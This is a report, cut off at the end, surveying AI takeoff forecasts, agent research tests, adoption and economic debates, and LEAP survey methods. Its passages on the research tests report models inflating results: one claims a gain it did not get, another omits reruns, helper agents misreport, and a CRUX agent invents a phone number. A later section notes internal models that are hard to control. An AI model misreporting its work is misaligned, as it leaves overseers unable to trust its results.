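| **Superintelligent AI researcher** | Surpass the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person surpasses the median one |
| **Top-expert-dominating AI** | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
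| **Superintelligence** | Surpass the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The model divides progress into three stages. For the first, it predicts when AI will automate coding, largely by extrapolating the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a stated success rate. For the second, it estimates how long AI will then take to match the best humans at "research taste", which means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI does all the research, and the question is whether each doubling of research uplift (how many times faster research goes with AI help) takes less time than the last.

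By this point extra coding makes little difference, as in *AI 2027*. In the fastest simulations, better research taste is enough to keep the doublings getting shorter. But in the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the simple model. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In the same team's older model, built for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 70% as long as the last, equivalent to an r of roughly 2.

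Eli Lifland, a co-author, used the model to estimate a 26% chance that AI will go from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance that it will take less than three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and manufacturing.

The new model also predicts a later date for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly beyond automated coder. With median settings and the same kind of time-horizon trend, the old model predicted January 2027, and the new one predicts December 2031. About two years of that five-year delay come from assuming that early AI systems speed up research less. The old model did not properly account for diminishing returns, and a bug made it overestimate the speedup from systems between today's and a superhuman coder. Including the computing power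 that experiments need and expecting slower growth in chips and staff each add a year. The remaining year comes from updated parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons.

The authors say that improving the model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did. A structural mistake can evidently move a forecast by years, and the new version could contain others. Kwa found that changing one parameter, which determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

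Within months, the forecasts reversed direction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Newly tested models had continued a fast trend in METR's measurements, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also required an automated coder to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate, but he reduced this to one year after seeing how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. The shorter doubling times follow a measurement, while the lower threshold is a judgement about what the measurement means, and other informed people could reasonably judge differently.

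In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to predict when the automated coder will arrive, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. It subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. On those estimates, uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

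If AI currently makes these engineers only 1.2 times faster, the wait grows to about 33 months. If the uplift is 2 but takes ten months to double, the wait is about three and a half years. The revenue method similarly extrapolates the leading AI company's sales to the level the authors think an automated coder would bring in.

The overall forecasts became only slightly earlier. For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but less so than agreement between independent forecasters would be, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three methods. The authors acknowledge that they could have been subconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed their existing views.

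The August version also accounts for the time a laboratory needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. The forecasts now explicitly assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down. A legislator can use them to see what pace of progress a law would have to deal with, but not to predict what will happen if the law passes.

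### Putting AI to work on real research

AI companies already use AI throughout their research. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol for tasks ranging from debugging training systems to running experiments. Anthropic reports that humans at the company make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction, but stresses that it has not achieved full recursive self-improvement. A few decisions can determine whether months of work are worth anything, so people could still contribute much of the value while making few of the decisions. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classified all three GPT-5.6 models as below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

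Independent testers have had trouble measuring this kind of judgement. AI agents do very well when a computer can score every attempt, for example by timing how fast a small model trains. An agent can then make a change, keep it if the score improves, and repeat. Open-ended research has no such score, so somebody has to decide what would count as an answer.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers that researchers had written but not yet made public, so an AI agent couldn't look up the answers online. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble what it was designed for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 for model use, and access to chips for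 experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

Reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. They had also started with ideas similar to those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed course. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

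The agents also had AI reviewers, whose criticisms overlapped heavily with those of the human experts. Agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A good human researcher who was told ten times that the evidence was too weak would probably gather better evidence.

Before the experiment, 12 of the study's collaborators predicted the results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents would produce a paper worth at least a weak acceptance. They were too pessimistic about engineering. Of the 11 who answered the question about it, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. In terms of the AI Futures Model, the agents looked close to automating coding and much further from automating research taste.

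Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, so the result was not limited to one company's model. A harder problem is that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much frontier progress comes from open-ended research and how much from patiently improving a score. If most of it comes from improving scores, agents with poor taste could still speed it up a great deal. Some evidence also suggests that agents' taste is improving. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, the newer Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

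Epoch AI's test in October combined open-ended invention with a numerical score. Two models had to invent a post-training technique that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a strong method that people had recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about it, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

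GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques. A more generous assessment would give it 35%, but its method also made training much slower. Claude Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance, although it reported a gain in its write-up. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments, which made a good score by chance more likely. Their transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate the results, yet Sol left the reruns out of its write-up and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

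Inflated results are a problem for the speed of research as well as for honesty, because if people have to check every claim an AI researcher makes, checking becomes another bottleneck. That bottleneck gets worse as the number of AI researchers grows. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. This suggests that some of the checking could be automated.

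Newer models also scored below the human method, even though their training data probably described it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, and Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up. Because these models had little need to invent anything, Owen and Bye think that carrying out ideas, and not just coming up with them, is still a bottleneck.

The test is demanding because it compares AI with an invention that succeeded. Most ideas that human researchers try don't lead to a better training method either, and a human team with the same 3,000 hours might have found nothing. The test also covers only one invention. Still, the two tests show that in mid-2026 you couldn't hand an agent a research problem and collect a publishable answer a week later. Owen and Bye add that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have done, so this conclusion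 could soon be out of date. The most useful evidence would come from repeating both tests with each new generation of models, which both teams plan to do.

### What forecasters expect

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey on the feedback loop itself. They surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times faster before 2029.

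The organisers defined progress as growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. A model that uses twice as much computing power and algorithms twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. Progress would count as three times faster if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

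Participants then gave new forecasts, assuming that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. METR takes this as a sign that such a result would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. High scores on day-long research tasks would change the forecasts little, because many participants already expected them by 2027.

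The conditional numbers are strikingly low. Even after imagining AI that beat human researchers at month-long projects, the typical participant thought a threefold acceleration before 2029 was unlikely. Participants may have expected experiments and chips to limit progress, or thought too little time would be left for the effect to appear. The medians are only suggestive, because there were so few participants and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. But they are a reason not to assume that a capable AI researcher would make an explosion certain.

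*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a larger continuing panel, conducted between 20 November and 20 December 2025. As an indicator of whether AI could help improve AI, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, already matching the forecast for 2030.

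The jump was smaller than it sounds, because 33% meant solving five problems out of 15. Before that, the top four models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. Still, panellists underestimated progress in coding, the part of AI research that agents have gone on to do best. Their error is weaker evidence about whether they would also underestimate progress in research taste, where there was no comparable score to forecast.

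In the pilot survey, experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about what would happen outside the laboratory. Both groups estimated the probability of extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed AI progress had become three or ten times faster, but the gap remained. The experts generally thought such an acceleration would mean AGI and enormous changes in energy use. Many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hinder these changes.

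## Judging how fast AI changes the economy and society

Even if AI research speeds up enormously, its effects on the rest of society will depend on how people use the results. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these effects will take decades. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Their argument also doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that people shouldn't become more sympathetic to their view because of a disappointing model, or less sympathetic because of a breakthrough.

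### Four stages from model to economy

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank presentation with the same title as the essay, divides the process into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Methods** | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| **Products** | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps professionals | Capable systems are often unreliable |
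| **Early adoption** | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| **Adaptation** | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and social norms have to change |

A capable model can be far from a useful product. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but practicing law is different from answering exam questions. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect sepsis early.

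Products also improve slowly when mistakes can do serious damage. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, since losing a practice game harms nobody. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and feedback, but this took more than two decades because each round of practice could be only somewhat larger and harder than the last. Office work is less dangerous than driving, but much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

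Then people have to use the product. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most of those users did so rarely, and workers used it during only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The comparison with electricity matters most for the last stage, adaptation. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. The big gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and hiring and training them differently. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so firms in many industries had to experiment. Such delays can also happen, according to the IMF (2025), because steam-powered industries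 were at first only a small part of the economy, so even large improvements in them barely affected the total.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect self-improving AI to meet the same limits, because most of them lie outside the AI. A system that redesigned itself overnight might propose a thousand promising drugs, but doctors would still have to test them on patients. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

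These limits apply much more to benefits than to harms. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal and accepted the argument about jobs but not the one about danger. In their May 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt. Their case against drastic controls on AI therefore rests instead on society's ability to strengthen its defences.

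### Testing agents on messy tasks

Much of Kapoor and Narayanan's work in 2026 has measured what agents can do outside benchmarks. They and 15 colleagues started CRUX, a project that gives agents long real-world tasks. The first task was to build a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review process. The agent succeeded, but it lost track of where to find its login details and made up a phone number for Apple's form. A person had to fix one of these errors. The run cost about $1,000. Making and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking the app's status.

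The experiment shows that an agent can now handle a product's code and some of the paperwork around it. It doesn't show that anyone will use the app, but some effects don't depend on people using it. App stores may soon have to deal with thousands of automated submissions, so the team warned Apple a month before publishing.

In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google hadn't released the code, so outsiders couldn't check how much of it the agents had copied. The group still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

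### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

Critics doubt that electricity is a good guide to how fast AI will spread. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors, rewire the building and perhaps move the walls, whereas an accountant in 2026 can get a better AI model through software they already have open. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in a reply published by the AI Futures Project that AI is already spreading quickly, citing its heavy use by professionals and how quickly ChatGPT gained users.

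Kapoor and Narayanan answer that having access to AI is different from using it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Use of the reasoning models then rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason. This helps Kapoor and Narayanan's critics, because it suggests that a company can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption with one update.

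A commenter on Alexander's reply suggested judging diffusion more strictly, by how long AI agents take to control real-world processes once they are able to. The commenter still has to sign some documents in pen and fax them, four decades after the people involved started using email.

AI might also do the work of integrating itself into organisations. An agent could read a firm's manuals, connect its old databases, write the training course and answer questions from confused staff. Adapting to AI would then be much cheaper than adapting to electricity, which required people to redesign factories themselves. But in 2025 OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. An agent also can't change who is liable when a patient dies, or persuade a trade union to accept new working practices. Integration would probably speed up most in young firms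 with few rules and little old equipment, and established firms would then have to adapt or lose business to them.

The most important reply is that AI might matter without first spreading through the economy. An AI laboratory is a single organisation whose work is almost entirely digital, and its staff are eager to automate it. If AI speeds up research there, the rest of the economy could look normal until a far more capable system arrives. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that this system would face the same external limits. Their answer is persuasive for drug trials and hospital routines, but less so for cyberattacks or a system its developers can't control.

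*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* criticizes the label "normal technology", pointing out that Narayanan's comments seem to allow for steady progress towards something like AGI over the next few decades. Replacing most mental work with machines would be an extraordinary change even if it took 30 years.

### What the two camps agreed

The two camps agreed in their November 2025 article for Asterisk that the world would not be normal if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade. They disagree about whether a laboratory could build it. Kapoor and Narayanan think building it would take a long feedback loop with the real world, while *AI 2027* argues that automated research could be enough.

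The article also predicted what AI would and wouldn't be able to do, and a year later some of those predictions have held up better than others. Both camps thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. That still looks reasonable, because models had started to max out most major benchmarks by April 2026.

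They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but it has already done so in mathematics and computer science. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of a new method for solving a famous logic problem. Sciences that depend on physical experiments are a harder test for AI.

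Their doubts about everyday reliability have held up better. None of them would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. If an assistant books the wrong flight one time in 25, the user has to check every booking.

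Kapoor and Narayanan had made a riskier prediction on their own, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025. The prediction has held so far, but the trend makes it less likely to keep holding.

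### From automation to economic growth

To estimate how much a technology will raise productivity across the economy, economists often start with a simple formula:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

The tasks are weighted by how much the economy spends on them. The formula also explains why steam had so little effect at first, since its large savings applied to only a small share of tasks.

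Daron Acemoglu applied it to the United States in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started with an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of work tasks, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of those within ten years. This left about 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI would cut the labour cost of a task by 27% on average. Because labour was only a little over half of the total cost, the total would fall by about 14.4%. The gain in productivity was therefore

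0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66% over a whole decade. Acemoglu then lowered this to 0.53%, because the experiments had mostly covered tasks that were easy for AI to learn.

His inputs are now out of date because they came from early studies of chatbots and image recognition, before agents could finish a day's work. The table compares them with a much more generous set of invented numbers.

| | Acemoglu's estimate | Generous example |
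|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 19.9% | 50% |
| Share of those that firms use AI for | 23% | 50% |
| Tasks affected in practice | 4.6% | 25% |
| Average cost saving | 14.4% | 40% |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **10%** |

The formula is less accurate for large changes, but the comparison is still useful. The gain in the generous example is 15 times as large as Acemoglu's, yet it would raise annual growth by only about one percentage point. That would be a substantial improvement, but not explosive growth.

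The argument for explosive growth has a different structure. A standard model of the economy is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α is about one-third. If a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 2^(1/3), or about 26%, because there aren't enough people to make full use of the new machines. If AI and robots can do everything workers do, the country can manufacture labour as well. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, and the extra output pays for still more machines.

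Suppose a $50,000 set of chips and robots does work worth $50,000 a year, and its owners spend 30% of that on more sets. Ignoring wear and tear, the artificial workforce would grow by 30% a year and double in under three years. Some of these workers would do research, which would make the next sets cheaper. At $25,000 per set, the workforce would grow by 60% a year. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as economic growth of about 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. They find it plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but they don't think the arguments justify high confidence in it.

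The two calculations differ on whether any essential work remains that only people can do. In Acemoglu's, AI makes a limited set of tasks cheaper, and the boost to growth ends once firms have made the savings. In the explosive-growth model, AI and robots take over practically all work, including physical work. If people still had to do a tenth of it, that would limit how fast the economy could grow, just as slow experiments can limit the pace of AI research.

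Kapoor and Narayanan add that when something is automated, its value tends to fall relative to human labour. For example, machines made American farmers vastly more productive and food became cheap, so farming is now only about 1% of the economy. People spend most of their money on other things, and productivity growth depends on how fast those improve. AI could likewise shrink office work's share of the economy, which would then grow only as fast as construction, childcare and other work that is hard to automate.

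### Adoption, revenue and jobs

The latest figures show AI spreading quickly from a small base. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's personal agent in a month and a half. Like ChatGPT's early user numbers, this count shows interest but not how much work people give the agent. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI in some way, but only about 12% asked it for help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

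Revenue is a better sign that customers find AI useful, because they have to keep paying for it. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. That was about 0.02% of world output. If revenue kept growing tenfold every two years, it would reach about 2% of world output by the end of 2029, which would be hard to reconcile with AI taking decades to change the economy. But many successful products grow quickly at first, and two years of rapid growth aren't enough to predict when it will level off.

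AI has had little visible effect on overall employment. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) put American unemployment at 4.0%. Hiring had stalled, but the fall in payrolls was well within the survey's margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. This is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month.

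The count could be too high, because executives may prefer to blame AI for layoffs caused by weak sales, or too low, because it leaves out firms that quietly stop hiring graduates. Goldman also estimates that construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Those jobs partly hide any losses in the national total, but they do little to help a graphic designer who has been laid off.

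Radiology is a warning against predicting job losses from AI's capabilities alone. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The profession is now projected to grow for decades, and Narayanan notes that this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI. The reason may be that a job is more than a bundle of tasks.

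These figures can't yet show which camp is right, because both expected mild effects at this stage. Even a sudden rise in productivity would be ambiguous, since it might mean that firms had finally reorganised, as factories did with electricity, or that AI had started to replace workers on a large scale. A lack of growth would also be ambiguous, because when a firm spends a year redesigning its work around AI, the statistics record the cost immediately and any benefit later.

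Evidence of how much responsibility firms give to AI would be more informative. If insurers let agents settle large claims without human approval, and keep doing so after the first expensive mistakes, one of the main barriers in Kapoor and Narayanan's account will have weakened. If agents keep getting better but firms still check everything they do, that would support the view that AI spreads gradually. Neither result would show how fast AI is improving inside the laboratories.

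### Models the public cannot use

Outsiders may now know less about those laboratories than they did a year ago. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

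If AI companies keep withholding their best models out of fear, AI could have a fast takeoff but slow diffusion. The electricity comparison leaves out this cause of delay. Factory owners were slow to use electric motors, but power companies were not afraid of their best motors and did not withhold them.

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the frontier. They argued against relying on restrictions, because dangerous capabilities would soon become widely available anyway. But outsiders can compare only the models they can use, so they can't tell how many months ahead an unreleased model is. Axios' account of what employees believe doesn't establish that either. Occasionally a published result shows some of what an unreleased model can do, as when Anthropic's internal model found the new algorithm for 3-SAT.

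Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deploying it, not developing it. For safety purposes, a model that writes its company's code and has access to the company's computers is already deployed, even if it has no customers. In a joint article, they and the *AI 2027* team agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and that information about capabilities and safety incidents should reach the public quickly.

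### Losing influence without a takeover

Slow diffusion doesn't guarantee a safe outcome. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of society without any AI seizing power. Firms currently need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have practical reasons to consider what people want. Those reasons weaken as AI takes over these roles. AI-generated content also shapes culture, while governments leave more decisions to systems that work efficiently but give citizens little say.

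Each step toward dependence on AI could be sensible. A finance ministry might follow an AI's budget advice because it is usually better than the staff's. After ten years, the staff might no longer be able to produce a budget without the AI, and a minister who disagreed with its advice would have no one to ask for a second opinion. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to stay in charge, and more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. Those people would be in charge only if they could still overrule the AI in practice, rather than merely approve its decisions.

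The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) describes a related path in which smaller harms accumulate. Manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička doubts that people would accept either path so quietly. He argues that both accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People form opinions about a technology, organise against it and vote for governments that promise to restrict it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

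Jedlička expects some groups to defend AI as well, because their jobs and investments depend on it. The two sides could openly clash, and countries could respond differently. For example, the European Union might cushion job losses through its welfare states, while China might control the technology and public debate about it. He calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity" and thinks it could begin before very advanced AI exists, because people react to what they expect.

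There may already be a mild example of this. Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026) that undergraduate enrolment in these programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026. Students can't know what the job market will be like when they graduate, but many seem to have chosen another subject.

Jedlička argues more convincingly that the transition would be turbulent than that people would keep their influence. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. A country that restricted AI after mass protests would also face pressure from rivals that hadn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolt. If they are right, protest would achieve most while governments still relied on human police and soldiers.

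## Putting probabilities on slow, moderate and rapid progress

Planners who need rough probabilities for fast and gradual futures can start with surveys. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has collected monthly forecasts from the same people through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run until 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, as well as about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Connacher Murphy and colleagues explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that they want to find out what these groups believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, and why.

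In the first survey, or wave, panelists read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030. The table gives examples from each.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research** | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Helps laboratories make rapid improvements to solar cells | Does years of research in months or even days |
| **Software** | Handles half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Handles almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Beats every human freelancer |
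| **Fiction** | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| **Household robots** | Load the dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly | Load it in any American home, as fast as most people | Wash up anywhere in the world, and fix the sink |

An ability counts only if AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used, so a panelist could expect rapid progress by 2030 and still think most offices would look much the same.

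*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Yarrow Bouchard, 2025) objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious. That scenario includes household robots that Metaculus users didn't expect until 2032, and panelists had no option for less progress. A LEAP researcher replied that panelists choose the *best* match, so stagnation would count as slow, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. But calling such an ambitious future "slow" could still have raised panelists' expectations of progress.

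Progress has since been uneven. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but that no longer describes mathematics. Panelists in 2030 may have to choose a single scenario even if AI is superhuman at mathematics while robots are still clumsy.

### A percentage that was not a probability

In the first wave, the organisers asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The experts' answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. These figures are widely quoted as the probabilities experts gave to each scenario, which the organisers hadn't asked for.

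Suppose a panelist is certain that exactly 25% of the panel will choose "rapid". That panelist answers 25%. Now suppose a colleague thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will advance so dramatically that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 75% chance that nobody will. The colleague's expected vote is

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 0% = 25%,

so both give the same answer. Yet the colleague sees a one-in-four chance of an enormous change, while the first panelist might consider rapid progress impossible and simply expect a quarter of the panel to misjudge it.

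The colleague's best answer depends on how the organisers score it. LEAP penalises the squared error, so the best answer is the expected vote, 25%. If the penalty were the size of the error instead, the best answer would be 0%, because that is the most likely result.

Asking for the probability that most panelists will choose "rapid" would not entirely solve the problem, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows. Imagine someone who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. They think the panel would recognise it 90% of the time, but would also mistake slower progress for rapid progress 20% of the time. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

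0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%,

which is much higher than the person's own estimate of rapid progress.

By early December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The LEAP team defended asking about a future vote because it lets them check the answers in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast progress was. That is a good reason to include the question, but titotal sensibly suggests also asking people directly what they believe.

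No calculation can turn the 23% into a probability, because nobody knows how each panelist interpreted the question. At least one superforecaster has admitted misreading it. The survey's other questions are less open to misreading, and most concern things that are easier to measure, such as electricity use.

### Economists and AI experts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) later used the same three scenarios, but asked for the probability that each would be the one a panel of experts chose most often in 2030. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. These are the average probabilities.

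| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economists** | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| **AI experts** | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| **Superforecasters** | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| **General public** | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The groups' forecasts are very similar, but people within each group disagree a great deal. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario less than 17%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For the rapid scenario, the middle half of their answers ran from about 7% to 20%.

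The questionnaire may also explain some of the similarity. It showed respondents the average answers of 361 experts from the first LEAP wave, including 47.9% for moderate progress and 22.3% for rapid progress. Those figures were vote shares, but they could easily have influenced people who were unsure what to write. The two surveys are therefore not fully independent.

In February 2026, LEAP gave its own panel a shorter version of the new survey. The median economist on the panel put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, compared with 10% in the original survey. (The 14% in the table is an average, which a few high answers can pull above the median.) The median superforecaster put it at 15%, up from 10%. Karger and colleagues point out that the two surveys differed in participants as well as dates, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

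### Growth, work and wealth in each scenario

The same economists forecast the American economy in each scenario. The table gives their median forecasts for 2050 and an overall forecast that accounts for all the possibilities. Growth is the yearly average for 2045 to 2049. Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Recent figure | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
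|---|---|---|---|---|---|
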